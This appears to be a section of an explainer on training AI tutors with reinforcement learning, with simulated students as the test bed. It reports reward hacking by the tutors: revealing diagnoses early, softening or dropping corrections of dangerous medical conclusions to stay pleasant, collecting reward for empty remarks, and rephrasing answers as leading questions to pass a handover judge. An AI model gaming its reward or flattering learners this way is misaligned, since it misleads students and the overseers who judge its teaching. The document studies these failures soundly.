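| Explaining | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying an answer | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Encouraging the student | 1.7% | 2.0% |

The fall in explaining and supplying answers follows from the gates. The increase in requests for justification is more interesting, because the tutor could have avoided handovers in other ways, such as giving analogies. But hiding the tutor's messages almost inevitably favours these requests, since a student that justifies a step writes down reasoning it can reread during the test. Research on people also supports asking students to explain their reasoning, but the increase only shows what works on this student in this test and doesn't add to that evidence.

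Under the mask, the simulated student loses everything the tutor said but still sees every word it wrote itself. A person would remember some of what the tutor said and forget some of what she wrote. The test therefore undervalues a clear explanation and probably overvalues getting the student to write things down. That could matter most for beginners, who often learn well from a worked example.

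Training reduced one useful move, setting independent work, to 0% of the tutor's moves. Human tutors give less help as a student improves and eventually have her do a problem alone. The benefit takes several problems to appear, but each of EDUARDO's conversations covers one problem and ends with a test. The student has to work alone in that test whether or not the tutor has prepared it to. In effect, the reward gives no weight to anything after the first problem.

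Encouragement stayed at about 2% for a different reason. It doesn't change the simulated student's score, because the student can't get discouraged or quit, and it is instructed to cooperate with the teacher because it will have a test at the end.

A developer could restore independent work by training on sets of, say, five problems and testing the student only after the last. The tutor could then get a higher reward by giving less help on the fourth and fifth. But each reward would require about five times as many conversations, and it would be harder to tell which message had affected the result. To learn when to encourage students, the tutor would need to practice with a simulated student that sometimes gives up, and it would then learn whatever the developer had assumed about why students quit.

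Written instructions can produce some of the same behaviour without this training. In the 100 situations, judges scored each tutor from 0 to 1 on how well it pressed students to reason carefully. With ordinary instructions, EDUARDO scored 0.44 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.48. When Macina and colleagues put the judges' criteria in the instructions, EDUARDO's score rose to 0.67 and Claude's to 0.92. EDUARDO used far less private reasoning, which makes it quicker and cheaper to run, but a developer who can pay for a leading model may get better results by prompting it carefully.

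### How to count a handover

Macina and colleagues also tested TutorRL and got very different results from the original tests. They used the publicly available version, eth-nlped's *TutorRL-7B*, and found handover in 83% of conversations. They don't say what penalty it was trained with, but in the earlier tests no version trained with a penalty of 0.5 or more exceeded about 25%.

The figure for the untrained Qwen model that TutorRL started from also rose, from 29.3% in the first set of tests to 93% in the second. The model was the same in both, so the way of measuring must account for most of the difference. TutorRL's own rise therefore doesn't show that it failed outside its own laboratory.

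The two projects define handover differently. TutorRL's judge flags the tutor for giving the full answer at the start, revealing all the key steps in one message or going through the whole solution without involving the student. The tutor may confirm, correct and clarify. EDUARDO's training judge flags the tutor as soon as it states the final answer before the student has, names the key method before the student has tried anything, or leaves the student only arithmetic to do. This applies even when the tutor phrases the key step as a question.

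Suppose a student opens the garden problem with "How do I do this?" and the tutor replies, "What do you get if you multiply the width, w, by the length, w + 3?" TutorRL's judge would probably accept this as a guiding question, but EDUARDO's would reject it because the student needed to work out that she should multiply. If she had first shown an attempt, as the fifteen-year-old did, EDUARDO's stricter rule would let the tutor name the method.

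The two sets of tests also used different judge models and different instructions for the tutors. The student always spoke first in EDUARDO's conversations but only sometimes in TutorRL's. Neither paper applies both definitions to the same conversations, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

Training with a penalty of 0.75 cut handover, as TutorRL defines it, by almost two-thirds. But on the stricter measure, the released version was only 10 points better than the untrained model. The tutor may have learned partly to rephrase statements as leading questions. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues noticed that versions with low penalties did something similar, breaking the answer into questions as trivial as what 2 + 3 is.

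A school therefore learns very little from an advertised handover rate of 5% unless the company also publishes the definition. It would learn more by asking the company to run a rival product through the same test, or by reading twenty conversations.

### Shortcuts in a medical tutor

Maths has answers that a program can check. In *ClinTutor-R1*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a tutor for medical students, whose pleasant but mistaken replies could eventually harm a patient. The tutor guides a small group through a case, as a senior doctor does on a ward round. During training, language models played all the students and patients.

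In early experiments, He and colleagues rewarded the tutor when the group reached the right diagnosis. The tutor learned to reveal the diagnosis early, which raised the group's success rate but left students without the chance to examine the evidence and argue about it. This result is similar to that of TutorRL with its penalty set to zero, though in a different subject.

Rewards for friendliness caused a different problem. When a student drew a dangerous conclusion, the tutor sometimes softened its correction or left it out to keep the conversation pleasant. People's ratings can teach a model to flatter, and a score for tone had a similar effect here even though no human students were involved.

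The final reward scores teaching, analysis and medical accuracy separately. A tutor that gives away the diagnosis loses marks for teaching even if the diagnosis is right. If a reply is medically wrong, unsafe or badly formed, a fixed penalty of −15 replaces all its other scores. This veto applied to 8 to 12% of replies early in training and to fewer than 2% later. When He and colleagues trained a version without the veto, its score for medical safety fell from 8.3 to 6.9 out of 10 on one set of cases, while its scores for teaching and for managing the group barely changed, so an average of the three would have understated the drop in safety.

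EDUARDO's developers found another shortcut. Some tutors made empty remarks while the student improved through its own attempts, and still received the reward. Anyone looking only at the reward would have thought these tutors were teaching. Macina and colleagues detected the problem by reading conversations and having a separate judge estimate how much of the work the student had done alone.

He and colleagues also had 200 medical students use the tutor. The students rated it 8.6 out of 10, slightly above OpenAI's o3 at 8.4, but they weren't tested on what they had learned, so the study has the same weakness as other evidence from ratings. The tutor's 88.5% success rate at correcting mistakes comes from simulated students, and a mistake counts as corrected if the student admits it in the next message. That admission may not show that the student has learned anything, because language models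 readily agree that they were wrong and people sometimes agree just to end an argument.

### Do simulated students behave like real ones?

Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, checked simulated students against real ones. They used about 1,900 online conversations in which human tutors helped middle-school students with maths on the Eedi platform. At each point in the conversations they set aside for testing, they had a model write the student's next message and compared it with what the student actually wrote.

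One of their methods had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 play the student, using nearly the same instructions as TutorRL's student. When the real student made a mistake, the simulated one made the same mistake about 2% of the time. Models that the researchers trained on real conversations did so 5 to 8% of the time. Even a model given a summary of the student's behaviour in that conversation, including the mistakes, did so only 19% of the time.

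The simulated students that worked from instructions alone also gave too many right answers, asked for information too often and rarely wandered off the subject. Real students wrote about four words per message. When a tutor asked whether a student was happy to enter an answer, the real student wrote "yes", while a simulated student thanked the tutor and named the option it would choose.

Matching a particular mistake is a severe test, because a student who adds the two sides of the garden today might multiply them wrongly tomorrow. Even a perfect simulation of her would often fail to match, and Scarlatos and colleagues say they don't know what the best possible score would be. For training, it would be enough if a class of simulated students made the usual mistakes about as often as a real class and recovered from them with the same kinds of help, without reproducing any one child's next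 message.

EDUARDO's student avoids one of these faults, because its instructions don't tell it to act confused and it really can't solve the problems it gets wrong. But its mistakes are those of a language model, since the researchers chose problems that are hard for this model, many of them from mathematics competitions. It can probably solve the garden problem easily, so the tutor gets little practice with someone who confuses area and perimeter. Macina and colleagues acknowledge that their student lacks the feelings, limited working memory and developing misconceptions of a human learner, and that a tutor trained on one student may adapt to that student's particular failings.

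Macina and colleagues' measure of gain also separates tutors poorly. Most capable tutors scored between 0.19 and 0.29. TutorRL, with its 83% handover, still scored 0.13, and an untrained four-billion-parameter model that sent the student an empty message 70% of the time scored nearly as high, at 0.10. The student can evidently gain a good deal from several attempts at a problem with hardly any tutoring. A fairer baseline would be a student that works alone for the same number of messages, because the gain would then count only what the tutor added. The researchers base their claims about teaching quality on other tests, though models also judge those.

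In TutorRL's simulation, Google's LearnLM 2.0 Flash raised the solve rate by only 4.3 points, less than half as much as the untrained Qwen model. A developer who chose a tutor by simulated gain would have rejected it. But in the British classroom trial described in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, students who worked with LearnLM did at least as well on the next topic as students who worked with human tutors. The trial may have used a different version, and human tutors checked every message, so this doesn't prove the simulation wrong. The mismatch is, however, consistent with a test that leaves the tutor's answers in view, because such a test penalises a tutor for withholding them.

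None of these projects compares simulated gains with what people learned from the same tutors. Scarlatos and colleagues didn't either, since they measured how realistic individual messages were. They recommend trials with real students before any wide release, and warn that simulated students may represent some groups of children worse than others. For now, simulation results can give developers a reason to try a tutor with people, or a good reason not to if, for example, the tutor confirms wrong answers.

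A direct comparison of two tutors would need about 1,600 students per tutor to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, or perhaps half as many students if researchers also had reliable scores from earlier tests. A typical run of EDUARDO simulates more than 25,000 conversations in half a day.

Researchers could begin with less work by simulating the Turkish experiment, whose exam results they already have. They could have some simulated students practise with its plain chat and others with its hint-giving tutor, using the original instructions for each, and have a third group practise alone. They could then check whether the plain-chat students score lowest, as they did in the real exam.
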